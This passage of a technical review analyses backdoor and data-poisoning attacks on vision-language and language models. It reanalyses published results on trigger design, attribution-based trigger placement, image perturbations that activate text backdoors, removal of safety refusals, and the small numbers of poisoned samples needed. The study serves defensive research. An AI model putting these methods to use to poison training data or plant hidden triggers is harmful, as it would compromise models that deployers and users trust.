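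Liang explains the gains as a competition between the picture's content, which makes the correct answer more probable, and the trigger, which makes the target response more probable. Anything that weakens the model's reliance on the content therefore makes the target response more probable, even if the trigger stays the same.

Suppose a trigger adds six to the log-odds of "banana" over the correct answer, and the content of a photograph subtracts four. "Banana" wins by two. If a new style cuts the trigger's contribution to three, the correct answer wins by one. An attacker could then strengthen the trigger, or hide part of the object so that the content subtracts only two. Hiding part of the object would make "banana" win by one without a stronger trigger.

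There is little direct evidence for this explanation. Liang used CLIP to measure changes in image-text similarity for four attacks. The clean samples lost more similarity than the poisoned ones for InputAware, DualKey and WaNet, and less for StyleBkd. But the published figures are totals over about 20,000 samples, and the average difference per sample was roughly 0.005 for InputAware and 0.013 for StyleBkd. Such small differences in four attacks are consistent with competition but do not establish it.

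### MABA

Liang's own attack, the multimodal attribution backdoor attack (MABA), follows from these two ideas. It uses simple, conspicuous triggers that don't depend on a particular style or model, and places them where they compete best with the content.

For the image part, an attribution method divides the picture into regions and finds those that contribute most to CLIP's match between the picture and a given question and answer. Liang runs it once with the correct answer, which gives a set of regions $m_c$, and once with the target response, which gives $m_p$. The trigger goes on the regions that support only the correct answer:

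$$m = m_c - (m_c \cap m_p)$$

In a picture of a sheep in an enclosure, $m_c$ would probably include the sheep. A semi-transparent trigger there partly hides the evidence for "sheep" and sits where the model already attends. The text trigger works similarly, with rare symbols around the words that carry most of the question's meaning.

The image trigger is a yellow oval, and the target is a banana. In the 2024 preprint, Liang and colleagues designed an earlier version of the oval to resemble a banana, which may have made the attack easier. Liang tested four other targets, including a chair and a bomb, and found ASRs on COCO between 96.3% and 96.8%, about the same as for the banana. The banana ASR is identical to one in the preprint at a 5% poisoning rate, so this test may be weak evidence about low rates, where the choice of target did affect VL-Trojan.

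The next table gives the ASR-G of MABA and the attacks it builds on. MABA with an image trigger alone extends BadNets, and the two-part version extends DualKey. The first score in each cell is for Expressionism and the second for Realism. The published headings appear to be reversed, because the OpenFlamingo scores match the earlier results only when the styles are swapped.

| Attack | OpenFlamingo | Otter | BLIP-2 | Published mean | Mean of all six |
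|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.13, 0.18 | 0.15, 0.19 | 0.94, 0.01 | 0.318 | 0.267 |
| MABA, image only | 0.81, 0.77 | 0.82, 0.80 | 0.21, 0.26 | 0.682 | 0.612 |
| DualKey | 1.00, 0.54 | 1.00, 0.56 | 0.09, 0.04 | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| MABA, two-part | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.17, 0.15 | 0.834 | 0.720 |
| Blended | 0.99, 0.98 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.98, 0.98 | 0.986 | 0.985 |

Liang reports gains of 36.4% for the image-only version and 19.6% for the two-part one. These are differences in ASR-G, not in success rate. The published means leave out the last BLIP-2 score. Including it lowers the scores but hardly changes the gains, which become 0.345 and 0.182.

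The gains come almost entirely from OpenFlamingo and Otter. Li and colleagues built Otter on OpenFlamingo, and both have the same visual encoder and language model in this comparison, so their nearly identical scores add little independent evidence. On BLIP-2, a VLM with a different connector, the two-part version scored at most 0.17, and the image-only version did much worse than BadNets in one style. Liang and colleagues suggest that BLIP-2 is more robust because fewer of its parameters change during tuning. But Blended scored 0.98 on it, and BadNets and DualKey had success rates above 99% on it when Liang and colleagues used the original data. So BLIP-2 is not especially hard to poison, but certain triggers seem to work poorly on it when the style changes. *BackdoorVLM* has since retested MABA on newer models.

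Blended outperforms MABA overall, but Liang and colleagues argue that its noise is easier to notice because it covers the whole picture. They give some support for this with peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when a picture has changed less. It was 14.2 for Blended and 23.2 for the earlier version of the oval.

It is also unclear how much the placement helps, because MABA changes both the appearance and the position of the trigger, and Liang doesn't compare it with the same oval in random positions. The two-part version also adds rare symbols to the question, and GCG's results suggest that such symbols may work without an image trigger.

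### Few trainable parameters

All eight attacks that Liang tested failed on LLaVA, with none reaching an ASR above 3.2% at a poisoning rate of 5%. Only 3 million of LLaVA's parameters were trainable, compared with 1.05 billion in OpenFlamingo. Liang recommends limiting the number of trainable parameters as a defence.

This protection probably fails above some poisoning rate. When Liang and colleagues raised the rate to 10% in the preprint, apparently on LLaVA, Blended's ASR rose to 99.34%. *ProjLens* also reports planting several backdoors in LLaVA-1.5 through its connector alone, at a similar rate. An attacker may therefore need more poisoned data when the connector is small, but a small connector doesn't rule out a backdoor.

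### The claim of 97% success at a rate of 0.2%

The study's most striking claim is an ASR above 97% at a poisoning rate of 0.2%. For this test, Liang assembled a much larger set of 350,000 examples, so 0.2% is about 700 poisoned samples. The examples came from *M³IT* (2023), which has 2.4 million instances covering 40 tasks; CC3M, a set of captioned web pictures; and data with altered pictures and text.

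The table shows the published ASRs.

| Attack | 700 samples, COCO | 700 samples, Flickr-30K | 1,750 samples, COCO | 3,500 samples, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MABA, two-part | 99.98% | 100% | 99.88% | 99.96% |
| Blended | 99.48% | 98.81% | 99.94% | 99.96% |
| MABA, image only | 95.32% | 94.31% | 97.50% | 98.06% |
| BadNets | 81.32% | 64.93% | 97.48% | 99.86% |
| LowFrequency | 76.52% | 96.25% | 93.52% | 96.35% |

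With 700 samples, only two-part MABA and Blended exceeded 97% on both test sets, though image-only MABA fell just short. The ordinary attacks also worked on most pictures, and Blended, which uses no optimisation or attribution method, did about as well as the best version of MABA. The result therefore depends more on how easily the model learns a clear trigger from 700 examples than on anything specific to MABA.

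It is also unclear where the two MABA rows come from. The preprint by Liang and colleagues gives the same CIDEr scores in all twelve cases, and nearly the same ASRs, for two earlier image triggers. One was the banana-like oval in a fixed position, and the other altered the picture's frequency components. The figures for two-part MABA match those for the frequency trigger, which had no text part. It is unclear whether Liang and colleagues ran the published version of MABA at these rates, so the table is weak evidence for how a combined trigger performs with 700 samples.

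The test was also easier than the experiments with fully restyled data. Liang doesn't give the share of altered examples, but the set included material from two other large collections. BadNets had recovered much of its success when 2% of the pictures were ordinary.

The 700 poisoned samples are about 30 times as many as the 23 with which VL-Trojan still worked, although the poisoning rates are similar (0.2% and 0.1%). Liang tried no lower rate on the larger set, and Blended was already above 98% on both test sets, so 700 is not a measured minimum.

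## Whether the image or the text part of a trigger does the work

A combined trigger can have a high ASR even if the model uses only one of its parts. Researchers can check for this by training a model on the full trigger and then testing it with one part missing. *BackdoorVLM* includes this test for four combined triggers, including VL-Trojan's. For most goals, the text part alone worked about as well as the full trigger, while the image part alone almost never worked. In the VL-Trojan preprint, nearly all of the success came from the image part. These results conflict less than they seem to because the experiments measured different things.

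### Twelve attacks under the same conditions

The benchmark compares three text triggers, five image triggers and four combined ones on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, each with 7 billion parameters. Tuning used about 20,000 clean samples and 200 poisoned ones for both models, a poisoning rate of roughly 1%. It updated the connector and the language model while the visual encoder stayed frozen. Each cell of the table gives the ASR on LLaVA-1.5, then on Qwen2.5-VL.

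| Trigger | Fixed refusal | Added sentence | Removal of safety refusals | Car to banana | Mona Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unusual word | 100%, 99.9% | 100%, 100% | 99.7%, 100% | 73.0%, 77.5% | 98.4%, 99.0% |
| Small noise patch (BadNets) | 0%, 5.2% | 0%, 0% | 32.3%, 37.2% | 17.1%, 19.9% | 0.6%, 3.0% |
| Wave pattern (SIG) | 0%, 14.0% | 0%, 0% | 31.0%, 34.6% | 25.1%, 23.4% | 8.6%, 4.5% |
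| Overlaid picture (Blended) | 97.3%, 64.3% | 93.5%, 29.9% | 95.4%, 69.0% | 70.2%, 36.3% | 93.8%, 72.2% |
| Replacement of the whole picture (ImgTrojan) | 99.9%, 94.9% | not tested | 99.7%, 100% | not tested | 98.9%, 79.1% |
| Word and noise patch | 100%, 100% | 99.2%, 99.9% | 99.9%, 99.6% | 77.5%, 38.8% | 98.7%, 98.5% |

A one-word text trigger was enough for every goal except car to banana. Triggers of several words or a full sentence gave similar results. Car to banana is harder because the model has to keep answering the question while swapping one object for another, and because the training data also contained ordinary questions about cars with correct answers.

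The small patch failed in almost every test. When the goal was to remove safety refusals from LLaVA-1.5, the model complied with 32.3% of harmful requests with the patch and 26.1% without it, so the patch made little difference. The training data for this goal showed the model complying with harmful requests that carried the trigger and refusing those that didn't. If a model can't detect the patch, these examples contradict each other, and it will comply some of the time either way.

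*BackdoorVLM* attributes the success of Blended and ImgTrojan to the large area they change. Area can't be the whole explanation, since SIG's wave pattern also covers the entire picture and did little better than the patch. *BackdoorVLM* suggests that the models are robust to this kind of regular pattern. Success also depends on the model. Blended worked on more than 93% of inputs for four goals on LLaVA-1.5, but on only 30% to 72% for the same goals on Qwen2.5-VL. ImgTrojan differs from the other triggers because it replaces the user's picture with the same image every time, so the model only has to recognise that one image, and nothing from the user's picture remains to interfere.

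Shadowcast, the remaining image attack, had an ASR of 0% on car to banana, the only goal it could be used for. It has no visible trigger and slightly alters pictures of one concept so that their embeddings resemble those of another. Car to banana is a poor test of Shadowcast because its designers intended it for similar concepts.

### From 200 to 1,000 poisoned samples

The benchmark's researchers repeated the weak image attacks on LLaVA-1.5 at a poisoning rate of 5%, or 1,000 samples.

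| Goal | Patch, 200 samples | Patch, 1,000 samples | Wave, 200 samples | Wave, 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 0% | 99.0% | 0% | 98.8% |
| Added sentence | 0% | 98.3% | 0% | 99.8% |
| Removal of safety refusals | 32.3% | 99.7% | 31.0% | 66.1% |
| Car to banana | 17.1% | 71.7% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| Mona Lisa | 0.6% | 65.4% | 8.6% | 92.3% |

A plain patch on LLaVA-1.5 therefore needs between 200 and 1,000 samples to produce a fixed refusal, while a word needs 200 or fewer. The benchmark tested neither trigger below 200 samples, so it doesn't show how large the gap is. *BackdoorVLM* concludes that all image triggers achieve high ASR at 5%. That is generous, given that some results are as low as 65%, and the claim hasn't been tested on Qwen2.5-VL, where the image triggers were mostly weaker at 1%.

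More passes over the data can partly make up for fewer poisoned samples. With 200 poisoned samples and up to five passes, the patch's attack success rate rose quickly for goals that only change the wording of the response, but the patch stayed unreliable even after five passes for goals that require the model to recognize something different in the picture.

### Removing one part of the trigger

The researchers trained each model on samples containing the complete trigger, then tested it with the text part alone, the image part alone, or both. The table shows the results for VL-Trojan's trigger on LLaVA-1.5.

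| Goal | Text part alone | Image part alone | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Added sentence | 100% | 0% | 99.9% |
| Removal of safety refusals | 99.9% | 0% | 99.9% |
| Car to banana | 66.2% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Mona Lisa | 96.8% | 0.1% | 98.6% |

The other three combined triggers were a word with a plain patch, the dual-key trigger and a simplified version of MABA. Excluding the car-to-banana tests, the text part alone had a success rate within two percentage points of the full trigger's in every test on LLaVA-1.5. On Qwen2.5-VL, the largest gap was 9.4 points, for MABA and the Mona Lisa. The image part alone never worked on more than 8.8% of inputs in these tests, so these combined triggers were in effect text backdoors.

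The image part contributes to the car-to-banana goal. On LLaVA-1.5, MABA's text part alone worked on 47.7% of inputs, while its full trigger worked on 62.5%. On Qwen2.5-VL, the rates were 37.8% and 50.1%. Calculating how much each part contributed requires a rule for dividing the success between them.

### Dividing the credit between the parts

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When One Modality Rules Them All*, use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors. With two parts, a part's contribution is the average of what it adds by itself and what it adds when the other part is already present. Let $a_\varnothing$, $a_T$, $a_I$ and $a_{TI}$ be the success rates with no trigger, the text part, the image part and both. The image part's contribution is

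$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a_I - a_\varnothing) + (a_{TI} - a_T)\big]$$

and the interaction between the parts is

$$\mathcal{I} = a_{TI} - a_T - a_I + a_\varnothing$$

The interaction is positive when the two parts together achieve more than the sum of their separate effects, and negative when they achieve less. If the backdoor activates only when both parts are present, each part contributes half of the ASR and the interaction equals the full ASR.

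Wang, Dai and colleagues calculate these quantities from the similarity between generated pictures, but the formulas also work for success rates. The next table shows the quantities for the car-to-banana results in *BackdoorVLM*. The image share is $\phi_I$ divided by the total increase from no trigger to both parts.

| Model and trigger | No trigger | Text | Image | Both | Image share | Interaction |
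|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, word and patch | 0% | 74.2% | 0% | 77.5% | 2% | 3.3 points |
| LLaVA-1.5, dual-key | 1.0% | 22.6% | 9.7% | 36.4% | 32% | 5.1 points |
| LLaVA-1.5, VL-Trojan | 0% | 66.2% | 0% | 68.3% | 2% | 2.1 points |
| LLaVA-1.5, MABA | 0.1% | 47.7% | 8.3% | 62.5% | 18% | 6.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL, word and patch | 3.0% | 29.8% | 5.7% | 38.8% | 16% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL, dual-key | 4.8% | 14.5% | 11.2% | 26.5% | 42% | 5.6 points |
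| Qwen2.5-VL, VL-Trojan | 1.5% | 51.4% | 3.2% | 55.9% | 6% | 2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL, MABA | 0.1% | 37.8% | 3.6% | 50.1% | 16% | 8.8 points |

The interaction is positive in all eight cases, though small. The dual-key trigger has the largest image share, probably because its patch was optimised in the benchmark to resemble a photo of a banana in CLIP's embedding space. When the task is to name the object in a picture, such a patch is itself some evidence of a banana. But the dual-key trigger also has the lowest ASR on both models, so a balanced trigger isn't necessarily effective.

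Adding an image part to the trigger can even make the attack less effective. On Qwen2.5-VL, the model trained with the word alone reached 77.5% on this goal, while the one trained with the same word plus a patch reached only 38.8%. On LLaVA-1.5, the score was slightly higher with the patch, at 77.5% compared with 73.0%. Each setting had only one training run, so it's hard to know how much of these differences is chance.

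Wang, Dai and colleagues used their method on InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits a picture according to a written instruction. They tested three combined triggers at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. On a scale where the full trigger's effect was usually close to 1, the text part contributed between 0.74 and 1.00 and the image part between 0.004 and 0.14. The image part's contribution stayed small even when they trained on samples with only one part of the trigger. Some of those samples had no text trigger, so the text part can't have been the only reason the image part had so little effect. The image triggers may have been hard for this model to learn.

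The interactions were negative in every run, from −0.006 to −0.22. Wang, Dai and colleagues suggest that the image and text parts are redundant or interfere with each other, and redundancy fits the largest values better. These came from a trigger that added a pair of glasses to the picture. At a 5% poisoning rate, with both parts in every poisoned sample, the glasses alone moved the output 0.22 towards the target, judging from the published scores. They added nothing once the text trigger was present, because it had already brought the output about as close to the target as it could get. The 0.22 may not come from the backdoor, since the score also rises when the output stops resembling the normal result, and glasses in the input picture could cause that without a backdoor.

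These results show that the text part of a trigger can dominate in an image-editing model. They can't confirm what happens in LLaVA, because a VLM differs from an image-editing model in its output and training.

### Why VL-Trojan seemed to show the opposite

Liang and colleagues trained a separate model for each version of the trigger in their component tests, using poisoned samples with only the patch for the image-only result and only the string for the text-only result. *BackdoorVLM* trained a single model on both parts together and then tested it on each part separately. The VL-Trojan tests therefore show whether a model can learn from one part alone, while the benchmark shows which part a model relies on when it could learn from either. A patch that works 97% of the time as the only cue can still go unused when it appears with an easier cue.

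This resolves much of the contradiction, but one real difference remains. The text trigger alone had an ASR under 1% in the VL-Trojan tests, while text triggers alone had a nearly perfect ASR in the benchmark. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this gap.

| | VL-Trojan's component tests | *BackdoorVLM* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | OpenFlamingo, 3 billion parameters | LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion each |
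| Visual encoder | Frozen | Frozen |
| Language model | Frozen | Trained |
| Poisoned samples | About 58 | About 200 |
| Passes over the data | 3 | 2 |
| Exposures to the trigger | About 174 | About 400 |
| Encoder used to design the patch | The victim's | Not specified |

The VL-Trojan tests probably used too few poisoned samples for the model to learn the text part of the trigger. This explanation has the best support because, in Liang's later experiments, OpenFlamingo learned one optimised text trigger almost perfectly from about 116 poisoned samples, with its language model frozen.

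Training the language model may also make the text part of the trigger more effective, since the model can then change how it responds to particular words. This is conjecture, because nobody has trained a model on the same combined trigger with and without freezing the language model. The visual encoder was frozen in both experiments, so freezing it can't by itself explain the difference.

The design of the patch is harder to judge because the benchmark's supplement describes VL-Trojan's patch as minimising the distance between patched and clean embeddings, whereas the original method increases it. This is probably a wording error, since the patch later proved much easier for the models to use than a plain one.

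### How an easy cue can block a harder one

The linear detector used earlier to explain VL-Trojan also shows how one part of a trigger can crowd out the other. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the target response. Each exposure to a poisoned sample raises the log-odds of that response by about

$$\eta\,(1-p)\left(\|\Delta_{\text{img}}\|^2 + \|\Delta_{\text{txt}}\|^2\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the two $\Delta$ terms are the changes that the image and text parts make to the detector's input. The factor $1-p$ comes from the training loss. Once the model predicts the target response with confidence, there is little error left to correct, and learning nearly stops for both parts.

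Suppose the text part changes the input five times as much as the image part. Its squared change is 25 times as large, so if training raises the log-odds by ten, the text part contributes 9.6 and the image part 0.4, which means the image part alone has almost no effect. If the trigger had no text part, training would continue until the image part contributed all ten, which would take about 26 times as many exposures.

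The benchmark's longer training runs fit this account. With 200 poisoned samples, the model gradually learned the patch for some goals when it was the only trigger. When the trigger combined the same patch with a word, the full trigger reached nearly 100% success for almost all goals after one pass, while the image part alone stayed near zero through all five passes. *BackdoorVLM* concludes that the model stops learning the image part once it has learned the text part. The numbers in the calculation are only illustrative, because a real VLM isn't linear and the calculation ignores clean samples.

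By the same reasoning, the image part should matter more if it makes the larger change. This could well have happened in OpenFlamingo with 58 samples, where the patch worked alone and the string didn't. One could check by testing the model trained on VL-Trojan's full trigger with each part separately, but Liang and colleagues did not report that test.

### When the training data requires both parts

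Negative samples keep the model from learning to respond to only one part of the trigger. The table shows how well the benchmark's plain patch and VL-Trojan's patch, each combined with its text part, worked on LLaVA-1.5 after training with negative samples.

| Goal | Plain patch: text alone | Plain patch: both parts | VL-Trojan: text alone | VL-Trojan: both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 79.1% | 81.7% | 9.3% | 98.8% |
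| Added sentence | 42.6% | 45.6% | 0.2% | 96.8% |
| Removal of safety refusals | 19.7% | 24.0% | 0.1% | 99.3% |
| Car to banana | 23.2% | 26.8% | 2.1% | 62.6% |

VL-Trojan's trigger now works almost like a true combined trigger. Training with negatives weakened the full trigger by at most six percentage points for these four goals. Assuming the model never refuses without a trigger, the image part's share of the credit for the fixed refusal rises from zero to about 45%, close to the 50% of a perfect two-part trigger.

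The frozen encoder must therefore pass on a usable signal from VL-Trojan's patch. Without negatives, LLaVA-1.5 ignored that signal because the text was enough.

Qwen2.5-VL made better use of the plain patch than LLaVA-1.5. With negatives, the full trigger produced the fixed refusal on 93.6% of inputs and the text part alone on 9.8%. This is surprising, because 200 samples with the patch alone had given an ASR of only 5.2%. The negatives may help because they use the same pictures and questions as the poisoned samples. The patch is then the only difference between a sample that calls for a refusal and one that calls for a normal answer, which makes it much easier to pick out. The gap was smaller for the added sentence, where the full trigger produced the refusal on 67.1% of inputs and the text part alone on 52.0%.

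*BackdoorVLM* concludes from these experiments that text still overwhelms the image, since the text part alone works more often than the image part alone. That is fair for the plain patch on LLaVA-1.5 but misleading for VL-Trojan's trigger on the same model, where the text part alone worked on fewer than 10% of inputs for four of the five goals.

### Which components learn an image trigger

The benchmark also compares training different parts of LLaVA-1.5, using only the plain patch and 1,000 poisoned samples. Some runs used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training small matrices added to them.

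| Components trained | Fixed refusal | Added sentence | Removal of safety refusals | Car to banana | Mona Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual encoder | 99.8% | 86.8% | 97.1% | 41.4% | 85.6% |
| Language model | 99.6% | 91.6% | 97.1% | 64.0% | 45.7% |
| Language model and connector | 99.3% | 95.5% | 97.1% | 64.8% | 59.5% |
| All components | 99.9% | 100% | 99.7% | 77.1% | 98.4% |
| Language model and connector, LoRA | 99.5% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 82.3% | 93.6% |
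| All components, LoRA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 21.1% | 99.9% |

The model could learn the fixed refusal whichever components were trained. For the Mona Lisa attack, which requires the model to process the image as a different picture, training the encoder alone worked much better than training the language model alone. Training the language model alone worked better for the car-to-banana attack, which changes one concept in an otherwise normal answer.

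Liang recommended limiting the number of trainable parameters as a defence. The LoRA results are evidence against this as a general rule. LoRA trains far fewer parameters than full training of the same two components, yet it planted the Mona Lisa backdoor more often (93.6% against 59.5%). LoRA usually needs different training settings, which could account for part of the gap. None of the runs trained the connector alone, and *ProjLens* found that a small patch almost always failed to produce a refusal in that case.

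BadVision and BadToken, two attacks with specially designed training procedures, had no clear advantage over ordinary training on poisoned data. BadVision, which trains only the encoder, reached 52.7% on the Mona Lisa, compared with 85.6% for ordinary encoder training, but it did less damage to the model's answers on clean questions. BadToken matched ordinary LoRA training on the fixed refusal but lowered the VQA score further, to 65.6 from 72.4.

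ASRs differ by up to seven points between the row for the language model and connector and the benchmark's comparison of image triggers, which uses the same patch and poisoning rate and apparently trains the same components. This gives a rough idea of how much results vary, so differences of a few points between models are weak evidence. Because all the runs used an image trigger, they also can't show whether text dominates a combined trigger because the language model is trained.

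### Activating a text backdoor through an image

A model that has learned only a text trigger may still be open to attack through images. In *Under the Skin*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to use images to activate backdoors planted entirely through text. They call this backdoor infection. The attacker doesn't retrain the model but needs to know its parameters and the original trigger.

The idea relies on the fact that models such as LLaVA process picture vectors and word embeddings as one sequence. If $\tau$ is the embedding of the trigger word, the attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ to the picture $I$ that makes one of the picture's vectors equal to $\tau$:

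$$\big[P_\phi(E_v(I+\delta))\big]_i = \tau \quad \text{for some position } i$$

An exact solution may not exist, so in practice the attacker adjusts the picture until its vectors come close to the trigger's.

Wang, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models from the LLaVA, InternVL, Qwen-VL and Gemma families on text-only prompts. Each prompt appeared in a clean and a poisoned version, so the share of poisoned data was far higher than in the instruction-tuning attacks. The text triggers also worked on inputs with pictures. In tests on COCO photographs, with refusals or negative remarks as the target output, they worked at least 99% of the time in 96 of 104 combinations of model, trigger and target.

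In most of the infection tests, the researchers directly replaced 10% of the picture's vectors with those of the trigger instead of altering the picture itself. This shows what would happen if an attacker could solve the equation perfectly. Of the 102 combinations with usable results on COCO photographs, 28 already produced the target response at least half the time without a trigger. In 32 of the remaining 74, the replacement raised the success rate by 50 percentage points or more.

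The inserted vectors sometimes disrupted the original trigger. In one version of LLaVA-1.6, a text trigger for refusals worked on every photograph when used alone, but on only 3% of them when its vectors also replaced part of the picture. The position or number of the vectors evidently matters in some models, although the theory in *Under the Skin* assumes that only their content matters.

Wang, Yang and colleagues claim that infection can raise success rates by up to 330%. That figure appears to come from a version of Gemma 3 in which the text trigger worked on just 18.5% of photographs and ten inserted vectors worked on 80%. The increase is large mainly because the text trigger was so weak.

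Finding real pictures that activate the backdoor was harder. Wang, Yang and colleagues tried 100 photographs on each of eight poisoned models. They succeeded on five models, with 100, 83, 48, 4 and 4 photographs. A general method that ignores the known text trigger succeeded on three, with 100, 71 and 24 photographs. Knowing the trigger helps in some cases, but optimised pictures can also push a model towards a chosen answer without any backdoor, so measuring the backdoor's contribution would require a comparison with unpoisoned models.

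Infection had no effect on Llama 3.2, which uses cross-attention and so keeps picture vectors out of the sequence of words. Even replacing 90% of the picture's vectors left the success rate at zero, although the text trigger worked on at least 71% of photographs in four of the eight tests. OpenFlamingo also uses cross-attention, so a text backdoor in it may be similarly hard to activate with a picture. However, Llama 3.2 is the only cross-attention model that Wang, Yang and colleagues tested, and an attacker could design a method specifically for cross-attention.

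## Whether the number or the share of poisoned samples decides

The clearest evidence that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the data comes from text-only models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker needs almost the same number of poisoned samples when the amount of clean fine-tuning data grows a hundredfold. There is less evidence for VLMs, and it comes from experiments with other aims, but most of it supports the same conclusion.

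### 250 documents in models of four sizes

Souly and colleagues first studied pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge collection of general text. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model received more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the data. They trained 72 models in all, three for each setting.

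The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text followed by the trigger and a string of random tokens. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when a language model assigns a text low probability, and they considered the attack successful if the trigger raised it by more than 50.

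The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, and the table shows how small a share they made up.

| Model | Training tokens | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

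This comparison is limited because the models trained on more clean text were also larger, and larger models tend to learn from fewer examples. That could have offset the effect of the extra clean text. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained the two smallest models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and the attack worked about equally well. So the pretraining runs show that the amount of clean data matters little over a fourfold range when model size is fixed, while the twentyfold figure combines the effects of clean data and model size.

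In experiments that needed less compute, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. Runs with different rates reached similar ASRs once the model had seen the same number of poisoned samples. However, the model needed more poisoned samples when many of them arrived in the same batch, the group of samples used for a single update. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn a backdoor, so it learns more from 100 poisoned samples spread over 100 updates than from 100 in a single update.

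### Fine-tuning with 1,000 to 100,000 samples

The fine-tuning experiments are closer to instruction tuning and vary the amount of clean data over a much wider range. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse such requests without it. The tuning sets held between 1,000 and 100,000 samples, most of them ordinary instructions, and training used each sample once. The ASR depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned samples.

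They fitted a formula to these results. If $n$ is the size of the tuning set and $\beta$ the number of poisoned samples, then

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

The formula includes the size of the set, but its influence shrinks quickly as $\beta$ grows. The middle column of the table shows what an attacker would need for an ASR of 80% according to the formula. The right-hand column shows what they would need if the share of poisoned samples decided the ASR.

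| Size of tuning set | Poisoned samples needed, by the formula | Poisoned samples needed at a constant 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 32 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 34 | 3,000 |

The formula is more reliable for the trend than for the exact numbers. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit about as well. A similar formula for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo predicts that 32 to 37 poisoned samples will make the model switch to German, but the runs needed between 50 and 90. The published constants are rounded, which may explain the gap.

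Those GPT-3.5 runs are good evidence on their own, because the attack needed 50 to 90 poisoned samples whether the set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. The required share therefore fell from between 5% and 9% to less than 0.1%. The training settings mattered far more than the amount of clean data. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a sixteenth of its highest value, the number of poisoned samples needed for an ASR of 80% rose from 20 to 90.

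For every poisoned sample in the Llama experiment, the tuning set also contained a harmful request without the trigger, answered with a refusal. These refusals train the model to comply only when the trigger is present. Their number always rose with the number of poisoned samples, and only the number of unrelated instructions varied independently, so the experiment leaves open whether the ratio of poisoned samples to refusals matters. The GPT-3.5 runs don't have this limitation, because their clean samples were ordinary questions of the same kind as the poisoned ones.

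A fixed number of poisoned samples is also enough only when they are mixed in with the clean data. When Souly and colleagues placed all the poisoned samples at the start of fine-tuning, the clean data that followed weakened the backdoor, eventually reducing its attack success rate to near zero.

If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned samples, inspecting data by hand becomes less effective as the training set grows. Suppose 50 poisoned samples are enough for a set of any size, and an inspector reads 100 samples chosen at random. The chance of reading at least one poisoned sample is over 99% in a set of 1,000 but about 5% in a set of 100,000. The larger set probably also has more contributors, which gives an attacker more opportunities to add poisoned samples.

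### When clean data pushes back

Clean data barely interferes with a triggered backdoor because it rarely contains the trigger. It interferes more with untriggered poison, since every clean sample of the same kind trains the model toward the opposite behavior. A comment on the LessWrong post *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* makes this distinction. The commenter suspects that clean data "pushes back" against an untriggered attack, and that this is why the attack did worse when half the training set was clean than when weaker poison replaced the clean samples.

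Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, nevertheless planted untriggered behaviour in language models with only 10 poisoned examples among 1,000 clean ones. The attack was meant to make a model mention a chosen year, animal, place or name whenever it carried out a particular task, such as writing a poem. The average ASR across 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters was 38.8%. They tested 16 versions of the attack on each model, and for 11 of the 12 models the most effective version had an ASR above 70%. Taking the best of 16 somewhat overstates how well the attack works, but an average of 38.8% is still high for 10 poisoned examples.

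This is largely because none of the 1,000 clean examples came from the targeted tasks, so the tuning set had no ordinary poems to counteract the poisoned ones. The task itself worked as a trigger, and the chosen word appeared in only 0.47% of answers to other tasks. A tuning set with a few hundred ordinary poems would probably make the attack harder, but the main comparison doesn't include such a set.

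Sun and colleagues also found that the same number of poisoned samples can have very different effects, depending on what the samples contain. Mentioning the chosen word five times in every poisoned response led to roughly twice the ASR of mentioning it once. The ASR fell from 34% with 100-word responses to 12% with 1,000-word responses. The models also went through the data six times, so the 10 examples amounted to 60 exposures.

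### Poison that works only when diluted

In all these experiments, clean data either weakens a backdoor or has no effect on it. But in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) describe cases where poisoned samples had little or no effect alone, and adding clean samples of the same kind created a backdoor.

In the main experiment, the poisoned samples were lists of numbers written by a language model, Qwen3-8B, that had been instructed to answer only in German. The lists contain no German, but a second copy of the model can pick up the first one's habits by training on such data, an effect called subliminal learning. Every prompt for a poisoned list included a particular first name, which served as the trigger. The clean samples were number lists the model wrote without the German instruction, for prompts with other names or no name.

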